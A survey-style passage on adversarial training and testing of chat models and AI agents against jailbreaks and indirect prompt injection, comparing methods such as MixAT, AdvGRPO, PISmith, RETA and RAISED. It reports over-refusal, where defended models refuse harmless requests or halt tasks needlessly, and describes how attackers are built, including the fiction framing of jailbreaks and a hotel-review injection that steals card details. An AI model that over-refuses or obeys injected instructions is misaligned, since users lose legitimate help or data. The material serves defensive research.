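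According to KataGo's training site, its software gained support for transformers in July 2026, after these tests, and the main run began switching its self-play to them in late August. A transformer now leads the site's ratings. These networks are much stronger than the small transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, so that network's 78% loss rate is a poor guide to how well they would resist attack. The ratings don't measure this either, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which trained to exploit the others.

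Playing strength in such games can be a very misleading guide to how well an agent resists exploitation. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes digital card game agents that were closely matched against each other but differed by 28 points against opponents trained to exploit them. The study trained only one of these opponents for each defence, so the exact gap is uncertain. Finding out whether KataGo's new networks still have the old weakness would require training a fresh attacker against them.

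## Chat models trained against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. In Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, but a jailbreaker can write almost anything, and someone has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. A defender who wants to train on the strongest jailbreak therefore has to approximate both the attack and the measure of its success.

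### Why the strongest jailbreak is hard to compute

A chat model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Projected gradient descent improves an attack on a picture by changing each pixel slightly, but a token can't be changed slightly. An attacker who adds ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible combinations. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known search for such additions, uses the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. It needs access to the model's weights, and it is slow. R2D2, an early defence trained on GCG's output, took more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion weights.

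Attack success is also harder to measure for a chat model than for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. A chat model's answer can be harmful, harmless, useless or somewhere in between, so researchers usually use another language model to judge it. An attacker trained on this judge's verdicts will also learn to exploit its mistakes, so a rising attack success rate may partly reflect harmless answers that the judge labels harmful.

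People have often found better attacks than automated search has. *MixAT* (2025) compares attacks on four open chat models, and a collection of human-written jailbreaks was the most successful on all four before any extra defence training. On Llama 3 8B (eight billion weights), the collection worked for 82.5% of harmful requests, while the best automated attack worked for 67.5%. But the collection is fixed, and it worked for only 5% of requests against a defended version of the same model. The automated attack, which revises its prompt after each failure, still worked for 70%. A defender who chose the strongest attack by testing the undefended model would therefore have picked the collection, which was much the weaker of the two against the defended model.

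Automated attackers have also improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing as one of its large reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker found more successful attacks than human testers in the same scenarios. Those scenarios involved prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent reads, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

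### Changing the numbers instead of the words

Before a chat model processes a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can change by small amounts, so a defender can attack them in the same way as pixels. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues used this shortcut in continuous adversarial training (CAT). For a harmful request x with embeddings E(x), the training attack looks for

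max over δ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, of log P(harmful answer | E(x) + δ).

The defender then adjusts the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and a safe answer more likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. A related method, latent adversarial training (LAT), changes the signals in the model's hidden layers instead.

Most of the altered embeddings correspond to no text, so CAT trains largely on attacks that no user could send. This matters because the allowed changes don't cover every real jailbreak. Rewriting a request as a long story, for example, moves its embeddings much further than ε. The floor from training therefore doesn't apply to the story, just as a floor for small pixel changes doesn't apply to a warped picture.

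The test results fit this explanation. On Zephyr 7B, CAT stopped every direct request and cut GCG's success rate from 85% to 12.5%, but an automated attack that rewrites the request still succeeded 55% of the time. R2D2 also stopped GCG completely on the same model, but a low-compute method that rewords requests using a list of persuasion strategies succeeded 65% of the time.

### MixAT

The MixAT method combines the two kinds of attack. It first rewords a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then applies the most damaging small change to the reworded text's embeddings. In half of the training batches, it skips the rewording and changes the embeddings of the original request.

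*MixAT* measures robustness by the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeds:

mean over x of [ max over a in {the attacks tested} of success(a, x) ].

The tests tried each request plainly and with six attack methods, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. AutoAttack uses a similar rule for images. The resulting success rate can be much higher than that of any single attack, because different attacks work on different requests. For CAT on Zephyr, the best single attack worked on 55% of requests, but at least one worked on 67.5%.

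| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra training** | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| **Altered embeddings only (CAT)** | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| **Reworded requests only** | 77.5% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| **MixAT** | 15% | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |

The paper's summary puts MixAT's rate below 20% and the rates of earlier defences above 50%. Neither figure holds for Llama 3, where MixAT scored 25% and a published LAT model scored 40%. The test set contained only 40 requests, so a rate of 15% means six failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%. Even so, the gap between MixAT and the two methods it combines is far too large to be due to chance.

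How MixAT combines the attacks also matters. A variant that trained on reworded requests and altered embeddings separately scored 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3. Its attack class contains both types of change but lacks MixAT's mixtures of them, which reach regions that neither type reaches alone.

MixAT's training did not include GCG, which remained the most successful attack on Zephyr and Llama 3. When GCG attacks made up a tenth of the training examples, GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5% on Zephyr and from 22.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3. This increased Zephyr's training time on one GPU from about two hours to 16.

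Another experiment tested whether training attacks need to be recomputed as the defence changes. When MixAT computed all of them in advance on the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded doubled on both models, reaching 52.5% on Llama 3. The method was otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that recomputing the attacks helps.

However, the protected models also refuse many more harmless requests. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The undefended models answered at least 98% of them. After MixAT, Zephyr answered 74% and the other three between 40% and 47%. CAT caused about as many refusals, while training on reworded requests alone caused far fewer. This suggests that the altered embeddings cause most of the extra refusals, perhaps because harmless requests that resemble a harmful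 one lie close to it in embedding space.

### Do larger models withstand attacks better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied this mostly with classifiers, where an attack's success is easy to check. In one task, spam filtering, GCG added ten tokens to an e-mail to make the filter misjudge it. The filters came from the Pythia family of language models and ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights.

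Without defence training, a model's size did not reliably protect it. For film reviews, the attack nearly always fooled the smallest Pythia model but fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. For spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one about fifty times smaller. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly reports that, among chat models of three sizes, larger models took more resources to attack with jailbreaks but were not consistently more robust.

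Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. Each round added 200 fresh attacks on the current model to a pool, and the model trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round required more.

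To compare the two sides, they calculated how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on training. Suppose the attacker's cost A grows with the defender's cost D as

A ∝ Dᵏ.

If k is 1, the attacker has to double their compute each time the defender doubles theirs. For spam, k was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. With k = 0.5, for example, the defender would need four times as much compute to double the amount the attacker needs.

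This comparison leaves out one advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, while GCG has to search again for each message. Larger models also took more compute to attack for a given amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the overall advantage if this trend continues, but none of the models they studied had reached that point.

They also tested how far protection carried over between attacks:

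| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **GCG, at the end of the text** | BEAST, a weaker attack, at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
| **GCG, at the end** | GCG, 90% of the way through | Mostly carried over for large models, less for small ones |
| **GCG, at the end** | GCG, at the beginning | No size was reliably protected |
| **Random tokens, at the end** | GCG, at the end | Small models gained a little, large ones hardly anything |

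The comparison between GCG and BEAST supports the strong-to-weak claim and goes slightly beyond the minimax argument, because BEAST adds 25 tokens instead of ten and so falls outside the exact class of attacks used in training. Random tokens were a poor substitute for a strong attack. But moving the same search to the beginning of the text defeated the protection, so an attack's position predicted transfer better than its strength did.

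### Training the attacker and defender together

MixAT recomputes its embedding changes as the model learns, but its rewording strategies stay the same. In co-training, a second language model, or the same model in a second role, learns to write better jailbreaks as the defender improves.

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, has one model rewrite a request as the attacker and then answer it as the defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that a model able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender, so its method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time.

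Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also train two models, but in alternation. Their method, AdvGRPO, updates the attacker for ten steps and then the defender for ten steps, keeping the other model frozen each time. A run lasts up to 500 steps. Each turn is much shorter than in the Go experiments, where a single attacker could train for hundreds of GPU-days.

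In AdvGRPO, the attacker trains alone first. If both sides begin untrained, the defender dominates, since refusing a clumsy jailbreak is easier than inventing a good one. Without the attacker's early training, the success rate of the fixed jailbreaks in WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% over three runs instead of 21.8%. The results without it varied widely between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Removing an ordinary model's refusals was no substitute for training it to attack. Several models modified this way would produce attacks, but the attacks were weak.

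To discourage blanket refusal, all these methods also reward the defender for answering harmless requests. In AdvGRPO, half of each defender batch is harmless, and a judge scores those answers as

helpfulness = (relevance × detail) ÷ 100,

with relevance and detail each rated from 0 to 10. A model that refuses everything scores close to 1 on the harmful half and 0 on the harmless half, for an average of about 0.5. It can do better only by telling the two apart. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame go further by letting the attacker disguise harmless requests as dangerous ones and rewarding it when the defender refuses.

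AdvGame's attacker earns a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. If the attacker's reward were the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer.

### How the co-trained defenders performed

The table gives attack success rates on fixed sets of jailbreaks, before and after co-training. Each method started from Qwen 2.5 7B, and AdvGRPO's attacker had 14 billion parameters.

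| Test set | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench** | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 4.7% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
| **WildJailbreak** | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
| **DAN** | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| **WildGuardTest** | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 1.2% | 23.7% → 1.7% |

The papers report different starting figures for the same model, so they must have tested it differently. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer than comparisons across a row. AdvGame made the largest cuts, but a version that started from Llama 3.1 8B refused many more harmless requests, answering only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. Qwen trained with AdvGRPO still answered 93.6% of XSTest's questions, compared with 95.6% before training.

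Training the attacker helped AdvGame, but two other choices mattered more. With the full method, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 8.5%. The rate was 16.6% when the attacker learned only the required format and not how to attack better, 30.8% when the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two answers, and 49.5% when the training examples came from the models' latest weights instead of a running average of recent ones. A weak result from co-training may therefore have little to do with the attacker's strength.

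Self-RedTeam and AdvGame were also tested against attacks that adapt their prompts to the defended model. Against AdvGame's Qwen defender, two methods that rewrite requests succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, down from 45.0% and 48.8%. GCG still succeeded 25.3% of the time. AdvGame trains only on readable text, so its training doesn't cover the unreadable strings that GCG adds to prompts.

Self-RedTeam did much worse against X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns and reads each reply before continuing. On Qwen 7B, X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 88% to 80%, while that of PAIR, which refines a single prompt, fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so its protection may not extend well to attacks that respond to the state of the conversation. But X-Teaming also plans with a stronger model, which could explain part of the gap. AdvGRPO's co-trained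 defenders also learned only from single prompts, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested them only on fixed sets.

None of these papers trained a new attacker against the finished defender. AdvGame came closest by testing the defender against the attacker it had trained with, which succeeded 11.3% of the time. But the defender had learned to resist that attacker, so the low rate is weak evidence that it would resist a new one, as was the case in Go.

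### When the attacker keeps using one trick

AdvGRPO's attackers became repetitive, like those that He and colleagues trained against an AI agent. They came to rely on a few kinds of story, usually a thriller or a crime novel, and varied little except the wording. The learning method encourages this. For each harmful request, the attacker writes a group of prompts, and training compares each prompt's score with the group average:

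advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose prompts using a crime story score 0.8 on average and prompts using another approach score 0.6. Both work fairly well, but the second approach falls below the group mean, so training makes it rarer. Eventually every prompt in the group uses a crime story, and the attacker no longer tests other approaches.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to keep the attacker's prompts varied by rewarding less predictable word choices. The prompts became slightly more varied, but the attack success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the attacker still presented nearly every request as fiction or professional work. A second method kept word choice from becoming too predictable without reducing the success rate, but it did not broaden the attacker's strategies either. Both methods act on individual tokens, while the lack of variety is in the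 plan behind the whole prompt. These measurements come from attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, so they do not show exactly how much variety remained during co-training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety in the attacks may explain why the defender remained weak on DAN, a set of jailbreaks in a different style. This is plausible, but the attacker's strength also mattered in their comparison. Replacing the 7-billion-weight attacker with a 14-billion-weight one made the defender safer on all four test sets, although the attack success rate fell from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and only from 25.7% to 24.0% on DAN. No experiment varied the attacks' diversity while holding their strength constant, so the cause of the weakness on DAN remains unknown.

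Results from other methods suggest that training against a changing opponent can make attacks more varied. In the Self-RedTeam paper, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its prompts. When the two were trained together, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. In preliminary runs of GPT-Red, however, co-training against one defender often led to a narrow set of attacks. Training against many defenders worked better because each had different weaknesses. Attacks found against one of nine defenders often failed when Wallace and colleagues replayed them on the other eight, which indicates that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

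### Testing with a newly trained attacker

Jailbreak tests still have no accepted equivalent of AutoAttack. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, IHO, which trains a language model to attack a particular target. IHO needs only the target's answers. A judge scores them for harm, and the training favours the prompts that lead to the highest scores. The attacker then generates new prompts and learns from them in the next cycle.

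The targets included versions of Llama 3 8B with CAT and LAT, as well as Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. They did not include any of the co-trained defenders. The table shows the share of 60 harmful requests for which an attack succeeded at least once in 512 attempts.

| Defence | GCG | Best other existing attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 53% | 73% | 73% |
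| **CAT** | 2% | 42% | 57% |
| **LAT** | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| **Circuit Breakers** | 0% | 32% | 62% |

CAT cut GCG's success rate from 53% to 2%, but IHO's only from 73% to 57%. It made one strong search almost always fail but left most of the weaknesses that a new attacker could find. IHO also succeeded against CAT on 53% of 40 requests it had not trained on, so it had learned more than a separate trick for each request.

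These rates are probably too high, because the judge sometimes mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one. Limbach and colleagues had a person label a sample of the answers that the judge had marked as harmful. They found that automated judges could overstate the success rate by as much as 213%, which would turn a true rate of 20% into about 63%. To correct for this, they estimated the chance that an attack had truly succeeded as

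1 − (1 − p)ᴷ,

where K is the number of answers that the judge marked as harmful for a request and p is the share of such marks that are correct. If p is 0.3 and K is 5, the estimate is 83%. This treats the judge's mistakes as independent. If the judge makes the same mistake about all five answers, the estimate is too high.

After the correction, IHO still clearly beat the untrained attacker it started from. The correction lowered the figures most for Circuit Breakers, one of the more robust models, so the uncorrected figures may also understate how much some defences help.

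Training against the target did not always produce the strongest attack. Limbach and colleagues also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an additional content filter, using 128 attempts per request. The attacker trained on GLM succeeded on 85.0% of requests before correction, while one trained on the less robust Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5%. They suspect that the weaker model gave the attacker more early successes to learn from. A tester who trains an attacker only against a well-defended model may therefore underestimate what one trained on a weaker model could do.

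## AI agents trained to ignore injected instructions

An AI agent can read web pages, send e-mails and make payments for a user, and many of its tools bring in text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in text that the agent will read. For example, if a user asks an agent to compare the reviews of three hotels and book the best one, an attacker could post a review containing an instruction to send the user's card details to an unknown address. The language model receives the user's request and the review as one long text, so it may act on both.

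A jailbreak comes from the user, and refusing is usually the right response. When an instruction is injected into a hotel review, the user is honest and still needs a room. If the agent stops work whenever it finds a suspicious review, anyone who can post a review can disable it. The agent also can't ignore every instruction from its tools, because a booking site may legitimately tell it to enter a confirmation code.

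He and colleagues therefore measure how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack, as well as the attack success rate and performance without an attack. They tested PromptGuard, a filter that screens text before the agent reads it, on the small open model Qwen3 4B. The filter cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 10.3%, but it also cut the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 44.5% to 25.5%.

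### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. Every attack repeatedly proposed a text, scored its effect, and kept the best attempts to revise. One version followed gradients, and another used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. A third had a language model rewrite its most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, watching the agent's actions after each attempt.

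The table gives the main results. They come from different models and benchmarks, so they do not rank the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching** | Markers or repetition direct the model to the user's request | 95% to 99% success |
| **RPO** | An optimised prompt discourages harmful answers | 98% success |
| **StruQ** | Training teaches the model to separate instructions from data | Success in every case tested |
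| **Meta SecAlign** | Training rewards answers to the user over answers to the injection | 96% success |
| **Circuit Breakers** | Training disrupts the internal signals behind harmful answers | 100% success |
| **Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor** | A separate classifier screens the text | 90% to 94% success |
| **PIGuard** | A separate classifier screens the text | 71% success |
| **Data Sentinel** | A detector checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
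| **MELON** | The agent runs twice, and a program compares its tool calls | 95% success |

Meta SecAlign, a model built from Llama 3.3 70B, shows how misleading a fixed test can be. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated messages, bank accounts and travel bookings. An adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. The training did make attacks harder, as the median successful attack took 37 queries, compared with 14 for Llama 3.3 70B. But anyone who can test an agent in private can easily make that many.

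Human attackers did even better than the automated search. On the 29 scenarios both attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Among individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

The competition also shows why an average over attempts is a poor measure of security. In one challenge, only 0.2% of submissions got past GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

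### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can fail because it is badly designed or poorly trained. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *PISmith* by trying eight attacks on the same defended model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt across 13 sets of tasks, mostly answering questions about documents and summarising them.

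| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Two fixed attacks** | 4% and 7% |
| **Three searches that rewrite each injection** | 11% to 21% |
| **Standard reinforcement learning** | 5% |
| **RL-Hammer, which trains on defended and undefended models** | 48% |
| **PISmith** | 87% |

Given ten attempts, PISmith succeeded almost every time. An attacker trained against the same defence with standard reinforcement learning failed 95% of the time, so a tester who used only that method might have called the defence robust.

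Standard reinforcement learning failed because a strong defence gives the attacker very little to learn from. The method compares each injection's score with the average of its group, as in the co-training of chat models. If an attacker writes 16 injections and all of them fail, every score equals the average and the attacker learns nothing. If one succeeds, its score is 1, the group mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The success then has an advantage of

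(1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242 ≈ 3.87,

while each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. The 15 failures together carry as much weight as the success, although they reveal much less about what works. The attacker may also copy its few early successes so closely that it stops trying anything else.

PISmith makes two changes. It multiplies the advantage of rare successes, by up to five in one setting, and it rewards less predictable wording when the attacker's output becomes too uniform. Removing the reward for varied wording reduced the success rate to 9%, and removing the extra weight on successes reduced it to 57%.

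More varied training data also strengthened the attack. Yin and colleagues first trained PISmith on 100 examples from one set of questions. Adding 200 examples from two other sets raised its success rate against Meta SecAlign from 87% to 99%. The effect was larger against GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model with OpenAI's defences against prompt injection. On the AgentDojo benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded in at most 2% of cases and PISmith in 24%. Adding training tasks from another benchmark raised PISmith's rate to 52%. The 24% therefore reflected PISmith's narrow training as well as the model's resistance.

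*AutoDojo* uses much less computation. Over six rounds, a language model examines the results of earlier injections, suggests why they failed and writes a new one. The only feedback it receives is how many user requests each injection hijacked. *AutoDojo* raised the success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 0% under the benchmark's fixed attack to 28.0%. Against a filter called DataFilter, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

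When every method had the same number of trials, AutoDojo beat four earlier adaptive attacks, including PISmith, against most defences. It succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard, compared with 18.1% for the best of the others. However, six rounds' worth of trials is not many for a method that must train a model, and AutoDojo starts from injections produced by two of the other attacks. The comparison shows which attack does best with few trials, but a patient attacker could run far more. AutoDojo also did worse than the fixed attack against some weak defences, partly because it must return an injection that differs from all its starting examples. A careful tester would run both attacks and count a success if either works.

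### Stored attacks and attacks found during training

StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers all used attack examples in training, and Nasr and colleagues blame their failure on how the developers produced those examples. Training on a set of attacks prepared in advance teaches the model to resist that set. In training with projected gradient descent, the defender instead searches for a new attack on the current model at every step. Nasr and colleagues argue that only this approach has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack the search covers. MixAT, the jailbreak defence, also protected chat models better when it recomputed its attacks as the model learned.

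Searching for attacks during training is still not enough if the search covers too little. Data Sentinel trains its detector with a minimax objective so that it resists injections adapted to it. The detector missed almost no attacks in its developers' tests, which included some adaptive attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' learning attacker bypassed it every time. One successful injection kept the form of the user's task but changed the meaning of the possible answers, a strategy that the detector's training had evidently not prepared it for.

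That attacker's progress also shows the danger of ending a test early. Its first attempts were simple and failed. Midway through training it had a few partial successes, which it quickly refined into an attack that worked. A tester who stopped before then would have reported that the defence was robust. The first cyclic attacker in Go similarly looked harmless for hundreds of GPU-days.

### How RETA makes its training attacks more varied

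A strong attacker can still produce narrow training data, as He and colleagues found when their attacker settled on two templates. Their defence, RETA, gives the attacker an extra reward for finding new strategies. The first stage of training works as follows:

1. The attacker writes an injection, and an undefended copy of the agent reads it while carrying out a user's task. If the injection succeeds, the program stores it.
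2. A second language model describes the strategy behind the injection, and an embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, x.
3. The program tries to reconstruct x from a dictionary of 32 basic strategies.
4. A judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the closest basic strategies explain the injection.
5. The attacker receives a larger bonus for a lower rating.
6. Every 50 training steps, the program adds successful but poorly explained strategies to its records and learns a new dictionary.

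Step 3 solves

min over z of [ ½‖x − Vz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ],

where V holds the basic strategies and z gives the weight of each. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero, so each new strategy is explained by a few basic ones. The bonus in step 5 is

1 − (rating − 1) ÷ 4.

An attacker that disguises its instruction as an entry on a to-do list may at first get a rating of 1 and a bonus of 1. Once that strategy is in the dictionary, an injection that uses a similar one may get a rating of 5 and no bonus, even if its wording is completely new. The bonus therefore depends on the strategy behind an injection, whereas the co-trained jailbreak attackers had varied only their wording.

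In the second stage, He and colleagues train the defender on the stored attacks. Before each tool call, the defender must write down whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether the call follows from the user's request. They reward it for avoiding the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning in this way. The check focuses on the user's request because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but cannot change that request.

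Genetic search, an attack based on that of Nasr and colleagues, succeeded in 23 of 40 cases against the undefended Qwen3 4B. It still succeeded in 20 against a defender trained with reinforcement learning on fixed attacks alone. Training on the generated attacks reduced this to 7, and adding the reasoning check and the full set of rewards reduced it to 3.

RETA trains on what Nasr and colleagues would class as stored attacks. The attacker improves while generating them, but it always targets the undefended agent rather than the one being trained. RETA's good results could mean that a sufficiently varied collection of attacks makes up for this, or that the tests were too easy.

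### How strong were the tests of RETA?

He and colleagues first compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences and an undefended model, using the most successful attack of each kind in each case. On Qwen3 4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. The gap was 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and averaged 15.8 points over the two models.

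Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks covered only 40, chosen because the undefended agent was vulnerable in them. Comparing defended and undefended agents on the same cases avoids this problem. PIGuard cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. For adaptive attacks on the 40 cases, the rate was 33.8% with PIGuard and 32.1% without any defence, so PIGuard gave no protection against them.

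RETA did much better. The table shows how many of the 40 attacks succeeded on Qwen3 4B.

| Test attack | Method | No defence | Meta SecAlign | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TAP** | Search | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| **Strategy** | Search | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| **Genetic search** | Search | 23 | 10 | 3 |
| **AutoInject** | Reinforcement learning | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| **RL-Hammer** | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 2 | 0 |
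| **PISmith** | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total of 240** | | 77 | 30 | 7 |

RETA's average attack success rate on Qwen was 2.92%. On Llama 3.1 8B it was 3.75%, or 9 successes in 240, compared with 12 for Meta SecAlign and 34 for the undefended model. A single case changes the success rate for one attack by 2.5 percentage points, so RETA's lead over Meta SecAlign is convincing on Qwen but not on Llama.

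An average also describes only an attacker who uses a single method. An attacker who could try all six would have succeeded in 3 to 7 of the 40 Qwen cases (7.5% to 17.5%), depending on how much the successes overlap. He and colleagues do not report this combined figure, which is the measure *MixAT* uses for jailbreaks.

The test attacks partly resembled those in training, since RETA's training attacker and three of the six test attackers learned by reinforcement learning. RETA did not consistently do better against these familiar kinds of attack. On Qwen, it reduced the three attackers' successes from 31 to 1, a proportionally larger drop than the search methods' fall from 46 to 6, but Llama showed no such advantage. The tests also differed from training in that the user tasks came from different parts of the benchmark and each adaptive attack optimised its injections against the finished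 defence.

The strength of the attacks on RETA is a greater concern. Genetic search had 200 queries per case, a quarter of Nasr and colleagues' maximum, and PISmith had 80. In the same tests, genetic search had a 25% success rate against Meta SecAlign's method, and PISmith had 12.5%. Nasr and colleagues' search had reached 96% against a larger Meta SecAlign model, and Yin and colleagues' PISmith had reached 87% against another version. The models and tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but gaps this wide suggest that the attacks on RETA were far weaker than the strongest possible.

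RETA also has drawbacks. On Qwen, runs without an attack took two to three times as long as before because the agent writes out its reasoning. The agent completed 60.8% of tasks when nobody attacked, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. Under adaptive attack it completed 55.8%, well below Meta SecAlign's 69.2%. Some runs failed because the agent treated harmless information as dangerous. In others, the agent identified an injected instruction but carried it out anyway.

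### Training a model to behave as if the injection were absent

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, looked for a way to train agents without making them as suspicious as earlier defences had. They found that models with those defences sometimes stopped partway through harmless tasks. In one example, the user had told the agent to change a password on its own. The undefended agent found the verification code through its tools and changed the password, but the defended agent stopped and asked the user for the code. The researchers suggest this happened because training had repeatedly penalised the model for following instructions in tool outputs and included few examples where following them was right.

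RAISED starts with a frozen copy of the original model. The copy invents tasks with simulated tools, solves them and then writes injections for some of the tool outputs. The model in training sees the same tasks, with or without the injections, and learns to match what the frozen copy did without them. If qᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution for the next token at point i, and pᵢ is the distribution of the model in training, then the model learns to minimise

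Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The target stays the same when the tool output contains an injection, so the model learns to continue as if the injection were absent. The rest of the tool output does not change, and the model can still learn to follow the legitimate instructions in it.

The table gives results on AgentDojo for Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google.

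| Training | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| **Meta SecAlign's method** | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| **RAISED** | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

RAISED preserves the agent's usefulness much better than Meta SecAlign's method. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the agent when not under attack completed 61.7% of tasks before any defence training, 60.0% after RAISED and 45.6% after Meta SecAlign's method.

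The security result is much less informative. Dhouib and colleagues limit their threat model to fixed attacks, chosen without regard to the defended model. Meta SecAlign's method scored almost the same as RAISED on this test, yet adaptive attackers have broken other models trained with that method in most attempts. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore doesn't show whether RAISED would withstand an attack that defeats Meta SecAlign. Finding out would require training an attacker such as PISmith against RAISED, and a failed first run would not settle the question.

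*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to ignore an injection. One trains the model to reproduce the answer it gave without the injection. The other trains it to reproduce the internal activations it had without the injection, at a few tokens just before the answer begins. Both methods used the same prompts, and the tests were single exchanges without tools.

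On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on answers and 29.6% after training on internal signals. A learning attacker, however, succeeded 57.4% of the time against the first method and 37.0% against the second. A developer who relied on that fixed test would have chosen the defence that did worse under adaptive attack. On Gemma 4 E4B, both methods stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but neither held up against the learning attacker.

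RAISED is closer to the method that trains on answers, which did worse under adaptive attack on four of the five models that Shah and colleagues tested. But RAISED matches the full probabilities of each token and trains on multi-step tasks, so its results could be quite different.

### Limits outside the model

Other defences assume that an injection may fool the model, so they restrict what the agent can do. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed sequence of steps that untrusted text cannot change, and rules outside the model control how the agent may use data. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the plan might be to open the file, find the amount and the payee, and make one payment. An instruction hidden in the file cannot add a step that e-mails the user's contacts to a stranger, however persuasive its wording. It might still supply a false payee, so the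 rules must restrict where payment details can come from.

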